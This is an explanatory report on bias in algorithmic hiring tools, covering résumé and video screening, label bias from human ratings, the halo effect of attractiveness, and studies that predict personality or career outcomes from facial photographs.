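# Bias in algorithmic systems that infer ability or merit from appearance and other proxies

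## What these tools take in and what they put out

Algorithmic hiring tools are programs that score, rank or filter job applicants, usually before anyone at the company has met them. Some use a résumé or an application form. Others use a photograph, a recorded interview or a computer game to estimate qualities that can't be observed directly, such as competence, intelligence, personality or what vendors call "hireability". Related software exists in education, but most of the evidence concerns jobs. The concern is that these estimates may depend on an applicant's race, sex, age, disability or looks, either directly or through something correlated with them.

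### One applicant, from form to folder

Ruth, an invented applicant, is 22 and wants a place on a company's graduate scheme, which has 100 places and about 10,000 applications. Those numbers come from an example in *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 21 working weeks to read all the applications.

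Ruth first answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. Recruiters call these "kill questions" or knockout questions, and a wrong answer ends the application. The ICO doesn't count this as a decision about her, since the software only enforces a fixed rule. In practice, the rule can be less clear-cut. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. On Talenteria, the testers asked which coding languages a candidate knew and set Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. A candidate who listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the verdict "No match". Talenteria replied that customers should keep such questions for strict requirements like licences.

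Next Ruth uploads a résumé and sits an automated video interview, in which she answers set questions on her webcam and software scores the recording. Some employers would also have her play a game. The software turns these inputs into features, which are numbers a model can use. A résumé yields features that represent its words, job titles and dates. For an interview, they represent the transcript, and possibly her pitch and pauses or how her eyebrows and mouth move from frame to frame. For a game, they represent her reaction times and choices. Programmers picked the features by hand in older systems, but neural networks learn their own, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which ones mattered.

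A model then combines the features into a score. The score's meaning depends on the training target, which is the quantity the model learned to predict. Nobody has a database of people labelled with their true ability, so developers use substitutes such as interviewers' ratings of past candidates or resemblance to the company's current employees. Some tools produce scores differently. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes "fit" scores in which the recruiter sets the weights for traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's models for initial screening. A general-purpose model can score a résumé against a job description without having had a training target specific to hiring.

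Say Ruth scores 5.8 out of 10. If the company ranks applicants and interviews the top few hundred, whether she gets an interview depends on the other applicants' scores. If it uses a cut-off of 6, she goes into a reject folder, and the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that this may happen before a human recruiter sees her application. Privacy International also used a cut-off of 6 in part of its trial. In an earlier round, identical copies of one résumé for a legal job had scored between 5.5 and 7.23, so the same person could have passed or failed. The software also sorted candidates into folders inconsistently. Several candidates for a technical job scored exactly 2.83, and it rejected two of them but left others where they were.

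The recruiter sees the results on a dashboard, which in one of the ICO's case studies marks each candidate red, amber or green and attaches their answers. The manager in that case is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the greens, perhaps some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A written explanation may come with the score, but it doesn't always help. In Privacy International's tests, Talenteria scored one candidate 7 out of 10, with an explanation that the candidate had under three years of relevant experience, against a threshold of seven, and lacked depth in human rights.

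### How common this is

The widely repeated claim that more than 90% of employers use an automated system to filter or rank applications seems to come from a survey in January and February 2020, before the current generation of AI existed. The claim appears in the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), and Privacy International also gives 90%. In the survey, published in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues asked 2,275 executives in the US, the UK and Germany about their recruitment management systems, the software that advertises vacancies and sorts candidates. Over 90% used it for a first filter or ranking, but that appears to mean 90% of those who had such a system, which was 75% of the American employers, 58% of the British and 54% of the German. If so, the share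 of all employers surveyed was a little under 60%. Every employer surveyed had at least 50 staff, and the figure includes those using a simple filter for a degree as well as those using machine learning.

The World Economic Forum article adds that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. *Hidden Workers* also reports an 88% figure, but for the share of employers who agreed that their process throws out qualified high-skills candidates for not matching the job description exactly. It is unclear whether the article's figure came from a misreading of this one.

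Recent surveys of organisations give much lower figures. In December 2025 SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, including for tasks like scheduling interviews and placing job adverts. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with under 100. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

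Lai and Hooley (2025), in *Student Recruitment Survey 2025*, analysed answers from 155 British employers of graduates and school leavers, and distinguished automation, which applies preset rules, from AI, which learns from data. About half (52%) used recorded video interviews. Of those, 73% left the judging entirely to people, 21% mixed people and software, and 3%, or about two employers, left it to AI. Among employers that screened résumés, 94% used only people. Full reliance on AI was most common in games, at 15% of the employers that used them, but so few did that this is perhaps three companies. Automation was far more common than AI, and 57% of employers that set numerical tests relied on it entirely. Employers are under pressure to go further. Those in the survey received 140 applications per graduate vacancy, up from 38 two decades ago, and 62% expected to use AI in recruitment in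 future.

Polls by companies that sell help with résumés give higher figures. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* puts the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human-resources employees. In Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026), 87% of hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. Part of the gap must come from the question, since a manager who pastes a few résumés into a chatbot can truthfully answer yes even if the company has no screening system.

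The low figures also have a weakness, because they rely on employers to say who is deciding. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. Decisions reported as "fully human" in a survey may therefore sometimes involve only a manager glancing at the candidates a tool has rated red.

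### Where looks come in

Some tools are designed to judge appearance. They take a photograph and rate the person's intelligence or conscientiousness from the face alone. Employers seem to make little use of these tools now. HireVue, the best-known seller of automated video interviews, stopped scoring facial movements, and the ICO saw no employer using AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotion in interviews. The employers it spoke to had all volunteered, however, so it was unlikely to find the worst practice. It did see software that predicts personality type from the language, tone and content of recorded speech.

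People believed that faces reveal ability long before computers existed. Physiognomy, the practice of reading character or ability from the face or body, is the subject of an ancient Greek treatise once credited to Aristotle, and the Swiss pastor Johann Caspar Lavater made it fashionable in Europe in the 1770s. Charles Darwin nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* because the captain, Robert FitzRoy, followed Lavater and doubted that a man with Darwin's nose had the energy for the voyage. In the 1870s, Cesare Lombroso claimed he could identify born criminals by their features. In the 1910s, Katherine Blackford sold American employers a system for assigning workers to jobs based partly on whether they were blond or dark. Scientists now class physiognomy as pseudoscience, and it has a bad reputation in large part because it was long used to rank races.

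Appearance can also affect a score unintentionally. In some countries applicants routinely put a photo on their résumé. A recorded interview shows an applicant's face, skin, clothes and the bedroom behind them, even if the vendor only wants their answers. Whether any of this affects the score depends on how the system is built. If the whole file goes to a model that accepts images, anything in it may affect the score. The applicant's face can't affect the score if the system transcribes the speech and discards the images, though their accent can still cause transcription errors.

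Many tools don't analyze faces and rely on other proxies, which are inputs that stand in for something not measured directly. According to Fuller and colleagues, most recruitment systems use a college degree as a proxy for skills and work ethic, and most exclude people who fail some fixed criterion, such as having no gap in full-time employment. One input can stand in for two things at once. An employer may read a career gap as a sign of rusty skills, but people, mostly women, also have gaps because they were raising children or looking after parents. Fuller and colleagues found that women made up about nine in ten of the Americans working part-time because of care obligations. A rule about gaps therefore carries information about sex, whether or not applicants are asked for it.

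### The vocabulary of unequal scores

Sex is one of the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. Others include race, age and disability, and people who share such a characteristic form a protected group. To compare groups, auditors start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through. Suppose Ruth's 10,000 rivals and colleagues are 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and the software passes 1,200 of the men (20%) and 600 of the women (15%). The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the highest:

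15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

That falls below 0.8, the "four-fifths" mark that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for when to look more closely.

If the company had told the software to mark women down, lawyers would call it disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If nobody did, and the shortfall came from the rule about career gaps, the claim would be one of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can still be unlawful because of its unequal effect. A ratio of 0.75 doesn't settle that claim, which depends largely on whether the score predicts how well someone would do the work.

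That last property is validity, the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure, or predicts performance in the job. It is easy to confuse with agreement with human interviewers. The World Economic Forum article, which promotes an AI interviewer made by the company micro1, reports an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to an AI interview or to ordinary résumé screening. Of those the AI interview put forward, 53% passed a later interview with a human, compared with 29% from the résumé route. That difference is real and useful to a busy recruiter, but it shows that the AI interview anticipates what human interviewers will like. It doesn't show how well these people did the job afterwards.

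### Three complaints that sound alike

Some people who call these tools biased mean that the score is wrong for everyone, and most of Privacy International's findings are of this kind. Its testers gave the same scripted answers in repeated video interviews for the legal job and got scores from 4.9 to 6.0. A résumé written by ChatGPT, with placeholder text in square brackets where the degree should have been, outscored the real one. The trial was small, with two platforms and a handful of résumés, and Talenteria says it has since moved to newer models. Still, an applicant usually applies once, and a swing of a point or more can decide the result when the cut-off falls within that range.

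Noise like that is unfair to Ruth but not to women as a group. Drawing names from a hat will have an impact ratio close to 1 over enough applicants, even though it has no validity.

Others mean that the score is less accurate for some groups than for the rest. Suppose the interview software transcribes most people well but garbles the speech of a man who stammers. He scores lower than Ruth even though his answers were as good as hers. If only one applicant in a hundred stammers, these errors will barely lower the tool's overall accuracy. Better data could help here, such as more recordings of people who stammer.

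Some people would object to a score even if it were right. Suppose a chain of shops finds that good-looking assistants sell more, because customers warm to them, and trains a model to pick out such people from photographs. The model might predict sales well, but people could still object that the company has turned its customers' favouritism into a hiring rule, or that nobody should have to submit their face for grading to get a job in a shop. More data would not answer these objections, because it would only make the model better at selecting people by their looks.

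Evidence that answers one complaint about these tools often doesn't answer the others. A vendor can show equal pass rates for men and women without showing that the scores mean anything, and a critic can show that the scores are unstable without showing discrimination. Many employers have done little to investigate any of these problems. The ICO found that many of those it spoke to had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair, and 56% of respondents to SHRM's survey said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

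## How human impressions become the training target

How closely Ruth's 5.8 tracks her ability depends largely on which substitute for ability the developers chose as the training target.

### What the model learns to predict

The cheapest training target is strangers' opinions. Developers show people a video or photograph and ask how competent or employable the person in it seems. The answers measure an impression, which may be related to ability but also depends on the raters' ideas of how a competent person looks and talks. Averaging over many raters removes their individual quirks, but not the prejudices that most of them share.

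Other developers ask the people in the recordings to fill in a personality questionnaire, and train the model to predict their answers. This keeps observers' stereotypes out of the target, but the questionnaire measures how people see themselves, or how they would like an employer to see them. A modest applicant will therefore score as less conscientious than a boastful one. If modesty is more common in one group, the model will give that group lower scores.

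A test score comes closer to measuring ability than a human impression does, but it records only how well someone solved a certain kind of problem on a certain day. That result depends partly on their schooling, their command of the language and whether a disability slows them down under a time limit. A video may also contain very little information that a model could use to predict test scores.

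Supervisors' ratings at least concern someone's work, but appearance and favouritism can influence them too. Supervisors also rate only the people the company hired, so their ratings can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

Finally, a developer can skip ratings and train the model to recognise people who resemble the company's current staff, as some game-based tests do. That target measures past hiring decisions. If the company has mostly hired men from a few universities, another man from one of them will score well whether or not he would do the job well.

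### The halo effect in human judges

Most of the published evidence concerns strangers' ratings, and much of that is about looks. The halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues such as intelligence. *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) pooled earlier studies and found that people agree about who is attractive, both within and across cultures. This agreement makes the halo effect matter more, because the errors would tend to cancel out if everyone had different tastes.

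People also seem to use attractiveness as a guide to intelligence. *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* (Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr, 2014) reports a correlation of 0.76 between how attractive and how intelligent raters found 80 faces. The correlation was 0.90 for women's faces and 0.50 for men's. But *Physical Attractiveness and Intellectual Competence* (Jackson, Hunter and Hodge, 1995), a meta-analysis, found that attractiveness affected perceived competence more for men than for women, so it isn't settled that looks matter more for women.

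A correlation like this doesn't prove that the raters are wrong, since good-looking people might really be cleverer. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, avoided this problem by altering how attractive the same person looked. They ran photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions through the beauty filter of a popular selfie app, and had 2,748 people rate ten faces each on a seven-point scale. No rater saw the same person twice or was told about the filter.

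The filter raised the median attractiveness rating of 96% of the faces and lowered none. Raters also judged the same people to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy when the filter was applied. The paper's regression lines imply that the average intelligence rating rose from about 4.25 to 4.7. Since a filter can't change a person's intelligence, the increase came from the change in the picture. The filter also made people look younger, which could have affected the ratings too, but apparent age predicted them much more weakly than attractiveness did.

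The benefit seems to run out for people already rated attractive, since the filter made no clear difference to perceived intelligence among the 79 people whose unfiltered photographs scored 5 or more for attractiveness. The filter may also help men more than women. In a statistical model that allowed for attractiveness, raters of both sexes gave men's faces higher intelligence scores than women's, and the gap was wider with the filter on. The paper also reports that male raters found women less intelligent after the filter than before, but this claim is shaky because the paper notes that the two sets of scores in this analysis are on different scales. The raters were mostly white and nearly all lived in Britain or North America.

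Attractiveness and intelligence seem to be only weakly correlated. In *Good-looking people are not what we think*, Feingold (1992) pooled earlier studies and found generally trivial links between looks and measured mental ability. In a master's thesis, *Beauty and the Genes*, Tauchner (2024) included only studies that used proper IQ tests. Nine of them, with about 50,000 people in total, gave a correlation of 0.13, or 0.10 without one outlier. Some individual results are much higher. In *Intelligence and physical attractiveness*, Kanazawa (2011) reported 0.38 for British children, although only 0.13 for an American sample. Gulati and colleagues write that the two aren't correlated, which goes slightly too far.

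A correlation of 0.13 between looks and IQ is of little use for picking staff. Of two people picked at random, the better-looking one would have the higher IQ about 54% of the time, assuming both traits follow a bell curve. With the correlation of 0.76 that Kleisner and colleagues found, the better-looking one would be rated more intelligent about 78% of the time. A model trained on such ratings would learn mostly about looks.

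### What a model does with a biased rating

Statisticians would call this label bias, because the fault lies in the labels, the "right answers" that developers give a model to learn from. A simple formula describes it:

R = T + bG + e

R is the rating and T is the person's true ability. G is 1 for members of a group that raters mark down and 0 for everyone else, and b is the penalty, a negative number. The last term, e, is noise, such as a rater's mood.

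Suppose two groups are equally able, but raters mark one of them down by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The employer sets a cut-off that passes 30% of the other group. On a bell curve, that cut-off is 0.52 standard deviations above the favoured group's average and 0.82 above the penalised group's, so only 20.5% of the penalised group get through:

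20.5% ÷ 30% = 0.68

Pass rates of 20.5% and 30% give an impact ratio of about 0.68, well below four-fifths. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will pass the two groups at the same rates. Its test results will look flawless because the developers check its predictions against the ratings that contain the penalty.

Real models don't reproduce ratings perfectly, and this can widen the gap in pass rates between groups. A model can't predict a rater's mood, so much of the noise drops out of its scores. Scores within each group then vary less, while the penalty stays the same size and so has a larger effect on who passes. If noise made up half the variance of the ratings within each group, a model that reproduced everything except the noise would pass about 17% of the penalised group for every 30% of the other. The ratio would fall to 0.57, even though the model's scores would track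 ability within each group better than the ratings did.

Deleting G from the inputs helps only if nothing else gives it away. For an applicant with inputs X, the best prediction of the rating is

E[R | X] = E[T | X] + b × P(G = 1 | X)

The model's prediction is the ability expected from the inputs, plus the penalty multiplied by the probability that the applicant belongs to the penalised group. If the inputs reveal nothing about group membership, everyone loses the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If the groups are defined by sex and the inputs include a voice recording, members of the penalised sex receive almost the full penalty, even though sex itself is not an input.

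The size of b is hard to establish because lower ratings for one group look the same whether the raters are marking the group down or the group is doing worse at whatever they are rating. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of T, such as output at work, or an experiment like the beauty filter, which changes the face but not T.

### First Impressions: a job interview in 15 seconds

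Much academic work on judging people from video uses ChaLearn First Impressions, a public dataset made for a machine-learning competition in 2016. It has 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds long on average, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Online workers watched the clips in pairs and chose which person seemed friendlier or better organised, for example. They also chose which person to invite to a job interview, and the organisers released this label later. The "invite to interview" label therefore reflects a snap preference between two YouTubers, and nobody checked it against anyone's job performance.

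Asking workers to compare people was sensible because they didn't need to agree on what 7 out of 10 means, but comparisons can't remove a preference that most workers share. In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) reexamined the original choices, which covered about 345,000 pairs. When a pair had one white and one African-American person, workers preferred to interview the white person 53.0% of the time. When a pair had one woman and one man, they preferred the woman 51.8% of the time.

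Those gaps look small, but models usually train on a score between 0 and 1 that the organisers calculated for each clip from the choices. By that score, the white person came out ahead in 56.8% of the same pairs and the African-American person in 41.4%, with the rest tied. On a bell curve, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations, almost as large as the penalty in the worked example. Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that the conversion may magnify bias. Averaging probably explains part of the change. Each clip appeared in roughly 70 comparisons, so its score contains much less noise than a single choice, and a weak but steady preference shows up more clearly.

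The percentages don't prove prejudice, because the clips may have differed in other ways, but the patterns for looks and age are hard to explain as differences in merit. Among white people of the same sex, the bigger the difference in attractiveness, the more often workers chose the better-looking person, especially when both were women. The attractiveness scores came from a neural network trained on the opinions of 60 people aged 18 to 27, so they are impressions too. Workers also tended to favour older men and younger women. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier analysis with the same result for interview invitations. A single penalty for age, like the b in the formula, would not capture these opposite effects for men and women.

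The earlier analysis also concluded that sex mattered more than ethnicity. But in the original pairs, ethnicity appears to have mattered more than sex whenever one of the two people was African-American.

### Booth and colleagues' mock interviews

Ratings of job candidates can correlate only weakly with tests of ability, even when they come from trained raters who watched a whole interview rather than online workers who saw 15 seconds of video. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) trained models on such ratings. They recorded 733 people, mostly students near the end of their degrees, answering six questions for an imaginary job as a manager or team leader. Research assistants with an hour or two of training, usually four per candidate, rated whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether the person would perform well in the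 job. The average of these ratings, the "hireability" score, correlated at only 0.15 with a test of general mental ability and 0.22 with a verbal test, so the raters were mostly responding to something other than what these tests measure.

The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical ratings, so that any gap between the sexes in the model's output would have to come from the modelling. If the women had interviewed better but the raters had marked them down, this matching would hide the bias. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on three kinds of input: the words people used, the sound of their voices, and the movements of their faces and bodies. They repeated this 100 times with different splits of the data, each time "hiring" the top 10%.

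The first figure in each cell of the table comes from the full set of features, and the second comes from the features left after the researchers removed those that revealed a person's sex.

| Input | Correlation with raters' scores | Correlation for women minus that for men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
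| Face and movement | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| All together | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.09 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

Nearly all of the predictive power came from words. Adding voice and video raised the correlation by 0.01 and lowered the impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.76. Video alone barely predicted the ratings, was less accurate for men, and produced by far the most unequal hiring.

Equal ratings can lead to unequal predictions. Suppose people who smile get slightly higher ratings, and women smile more. The model will then predict higher ratings for women, even though the raters, who also heard the answers, rated the men just as highly.

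The impact ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so chance alone will push it below 1. Choosing 52 of these 524 people by lottery would give an average ratio of about 0.82. So 0.87 is no sign of bias, and 0.76 is only a little worse than a lottery, but the 0.52 for video is much worse.

To remove the features that revealed sex, the researchers trained a second model to guess it, deleted the ten features that helped most, and repeated this until the model guessed about as well as chance. This removed about a third of the word features, 94% of the voice features and essentially all of the visual ones, which is why the video model's impact ratio ended up where random selection would put it. The result was better for the model with all three inputs, which lost some accuracy but became equally accurate for men and women, and its impact ratio rose to 0.87. The researchers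 also tried rescaling the features separately for men and women, but this raised the ratio only to 0.81 and did not change the difference in accuracy. US law has also banned adjusting employment test scores by group since 1991.

The same team soon found that a model can widen a gap in its labels. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) describes mock interviews with 511 students, and this time the men and women weren't matched. Raters scored the women 0.11 standard deviations higher than the men on hireability, and in the model's scores the gap was 0.37. For perceived intelligence, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.29. Hiring the top tenth gave an impact ratio of 1 using the raters' scores, but 0.7 using the model's. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the model's scores were less spread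 out, which is the bunching effect from the formula. But the paper also describes a 2016 experiment by Muralidhar and colleagues in which the software often rated men substantially higher than women on professional and social skills.

These experiments used older models, with features that someone could list and delete ten at a time. That is much harder with a neural network that learns its own features. The experiments also compared only men and women. *Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024) says that research on looks has lagged behind research on sex and race. It does cite work in which language models judged personality from interview transcripts and gave more attractive people higher scores for extraversion and conscientiousness. A transcript doesn't show a face, so the explanation may be that attractive people talk more confidently.

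## What a still photograph reveals about ability

Strangers' ratings of a face depend heavily on looks, but the face might still contain real information about ability that people miss and a computer might find. Researchers have tested this for intelligence, with mostly discouraging results. They have more data on personality, including data from a study that links personality scores computed from LinkedIn photographs to the careers of about 96,000 business graduates.

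### Guessing intelligence from a face

In the usual experiment, researchers give people an IQ test, photograph them and ask strangers to guess how intelligent they are. For *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, Kleisner and colleagues tested 80 biology students in Prague, half of them men, and photographed them with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. Another 85 people rated every face for intelligence, and 75 more rated the faces for attractiveness.

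The raters judged men's intelligence better than chance, but not women's. Among the men, IQ accounted for about 19% of the variation in average ratings that age and attractiveness left unexplained. That figure is based on the average of 85 people's guesses, and averaging cancels out individual errors. A recruiter looking at a photograph is guessing alone, so the more relevant figure is the average correlation between one rater's guesses and the men's IQs, which was only 0.061 after allowing for attractiveness.

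*Blinded by Beauty*, a 2016 paper by Talamas and colleagues, points out that the link between guesses and IQ appeared only after the adjustment for attractiveness. In the raw ratings, the halo effect hid whatever the raters had noticed, and a recruiter can't subtract that effect. The same paper cites work by Zebrowitz and colleagues in which guesses beat chance for photographs from childhood, puberty and middle adulthood, but not from adolescence or late adulthood. It's hard to see why intelligence would show in a face at puberty and in middle age but not in adolescence, so some of these results may be luck.

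Kleisner and colleagues also marked 72 points on each photograph to test whether face shape was related to IQ. They found no relation in either sex, though with 40 people in each group they could have missed a weak one. Raters nevertheless agreed that long faces with a large nose, widely spaced eyes and a pointed chin looked more intelligent.

*How smart does your profile image look?* (Wei and Stillwell, 2016) used a much larger sample of 1,122 Facebook users who had taken a 20-question test of reasoning with patterns. Each user's profile picture received at least 24 ratings from strangers. The raters agreed closely, and their ratings were somewhat related to the test scores of both men and women. Wei and Stillwell then used software to measure the colours, textures, composition and faces in each picture, and trained a model to predict the test scores. The model did about as well as the raters,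 on a task the researchers describe as difficult even for humans.

But the pictures weren't standardized like passport photographs, and about 16% showed no person at all, only a cartoon, an animal or a sign, for example. People with higher scores tended to use clear, simple pictures with less pink, purple and red, and with their faces filling less of the frame. These features depend on how someone chooses or crops a picture, and Ruth could quickly change them if she knew about them. Smiling and wearing glasses made people look more intelligent but had no detectable relation to their scores.

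### A network that predicts personality

Most of the recent argument is about personality instead. Psychologists often describe personality with the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits are not abilities, but employers care about some of them, especially conscientiousness.

*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) reports on neural networks trained to predict these traits from photographs. The volunteers were Russian-speaking adults who answered advertisements on social networks, filled in a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded pictures of themselves. The researchers asked for a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing careless answers, celebrities, obvious fakes and poor pictures, they had 12,447 people and 31,367 images.

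The system first converts each picture to greyscale, crops it to the face and lines up the eyes. One network then turns the face into a list of 128 numbers. The team had trained this network on about two million photographs from the internet to tell people apart, so the numbers should stay much the same across different pictures of one person. A second network predicts the five questionnaire scores from that list. The researchers trained separate versions for men and women and tested them on 1,245 people whose data they had held back from training.

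The correlations between predicted and actual questionnaire scores averaged 0.24, ranging from 0.14 for openness in women to 0.36 for conscientiousness in men. Kachur and colleagues call this modest and say it can hardly replace ordinary personality tests, but they point out that it beats the average stranger who meets someone in person. A person's relatives and colleagues, who know them well, do better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.49. Only two of the network's ten results, both for conscientiousness, fall within that range.

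The networks detected some real signal, since noise would not produce correlations like these in people outside the training data, but it's less clear what that signal is. In the questionnaires, people who scored higher on openness tended to score higher on agreeableness. In the networks' predictions, this relation was reversed for both sexes, so the predicted "openness" score doesn't behave much like openness. Kachur and colleagues also found that many traits were more strongly correlated with each other in the predictions than in people's answers. They suggest that this could have a biological basis or come from consistent differences in picture quality.

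### What a weak correlation means for one applicant

Suppose Ruth's photograph puts her above the median for conscientiousness. If the score and the trait both follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the probability that she really is above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the score S and the trait T are measured in standard deviations from the average, then T = rS + √(1 − r²) × E, where E is the part of the trait that the score doesn't predict. On a graph of S against E, the applicants form a round cloud, so the share of them in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. Applicants with above-average scores fill one half of the graph, and those with above-average traits fill another half, tilted relative to the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing that by π, the angle of the half with above-average scores, gives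 the formula.

If a score correlates with a trait at r = 0.2, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen people will rank higher on the trait about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 54% for the network's worst result, r = 0.14, and 62% for its best, r = 0.36. If Ruth's employer used a score with r = 0.2 to cut 10,000 applicants to 5,000, it would reject about 2,180 people who were more conscientious than the median applicant and keep the same number who were less conscientious than the median.

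A score this weak can still be useful to an employer that hires very few of its applicants. If it filled its 100 graduate places with the highest scorers, they would average about half a standard deviation above the mean for conscientiousness, and about 29 of them would be below average, compared with 50 if it had chosen at random. Kachur and colleagues similarly argue that a fast, inexpensive method can be useful over many decisions even if it is often wrong. That overall benefit doesn't help the people it misjudges. Conscientiousness here also means how people would describe themselves on a questionnaire, which is quite different from how well they would do the job.

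### The faces of 96,000 business graduates

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) applied an updated version of this network to LinkedIn photographs of people with MBAs and called the resulting personality scores the "Photo Big 5". They report that these scores predict careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background do, and that people earn more when their scores suit their occupation. The detailed figures below are from the March 2025 draft (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025).

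The researchers started with 235,930 people who graduated from 110 American business schools from 2000 to 2023. About 146,000 had a profile picture. The software rejected a quarter of those pictures, for reasons such as uneven lighting or a second face. After dropping people whose first job was abroad, the researchers were left with 70,593 men and 26,316 women. The updated network was trained on data from 128,453 people, about ten times as many as the original.

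They then estimated how each outcome varied with the five scores. They used those estimates to rank people by how "desirable" their personality was, meaning how good an outcome their combination of scores predicted, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

| Gap between top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school, with controls | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
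| First pay after the MBA, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, also allowing for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photo, and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| First pay, allowing for occupation as well | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Growth in pay to the fifth year, with controls | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The study uses estimated salaries, not actual ones. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimated them from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. Two graduates with the same details would get much the same estimate even if one had negotiated a far higher salary. The study therefore mostly shows what kinds of jobs people with different faces ended up in, and provides little evidence of how well they did those jobs.

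Guenzel and colleagues compare the 4.3% for men with the 3.5% pay gap between Black and white men, and with the 1.4% associated with being one standard deviation more attractive. The second comparison makes the personality scores look stronger than they are, because the 4.3% is the difference between the top and bottom fifths, whose averages are 2.8 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. Dividing 4.3% by 2.8 gives about 1.5% per standard deviation, almost the same as for attractiveness. The researchers also state in the draft that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

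For a subset of 1,374 students at several top schools, the researchers had grades and scores on the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools. The photo scores were only weakly correlated with these measures, averaging 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women, ignoring sign. However, women who scored high for extraversion tended to do worse on the quantitative part of the GMAT (−0.30). Top schools admit few people with low test scores, which can weaken such correlations. Guenzel and colleagues count the weak link as an advantage, because it means the photo scores add information that grades don't. But an employer who wants to know how clever Ruth is would learn almost nothing from her photo scores.

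Among the top-school students, the pay gap between men with the most and least desirable scores was 22%, far larger than in the full sample. This figure deserves little weight because, by a rough calculation, fitting five scores to noise alone in a sample that small would produce a gap of more than 10%.

The personality scores also correlate differently among the male MBA graduates than among the men in Kachur and colleagues' test data. In the test data, the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness was 0.41 in the questionnaires and 0.55 in the network's predictions. Among the graduates, it was −0.30. The correlation between extraversion and openness was −0.09 in the earlier predictions and 0.74 among the graduates. The new version of the network, the different population, or a mistake might explain these differences. Until the cause is known, it isn't safe to assume that the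 accuracy measured in 2020 applies to the graduates.

None of the graduates took a personality test, as Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, acknowledges. The study therefore can't show whether the scores measured the graduates' personalities, or whether they were equally accurate for everyone. Kachur and colleagues' original volunteers were mostly white, while about 12% of the MBA graduates were Asian and 5% Black.

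### Grooming, cameras and class

A photograph contains much besides a face, and any of it might explain the link with pay. For instance, someone with a good job can afford a good photographer. The software estimated that the men were 34 on average in their pictures, nearly five years above the average age at graduation, so many of the pictures were probably taken after the men had started the jobs that the pictures were meant to predict.

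Guenzel and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. They controlled for blurriness, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and the probability that someone had retouched the picture. In laboratory photographs of people making different faces, the scores changed little between a neutral expression and a smile, the two expressions found in 93% of the LinkedIn pictures. They also compared two photographs of each of 273 people, one from LinkedIn and one from a school directory, taken eight years earlier on average. The scores matched fairly well, even though many directory pictures were black and white.

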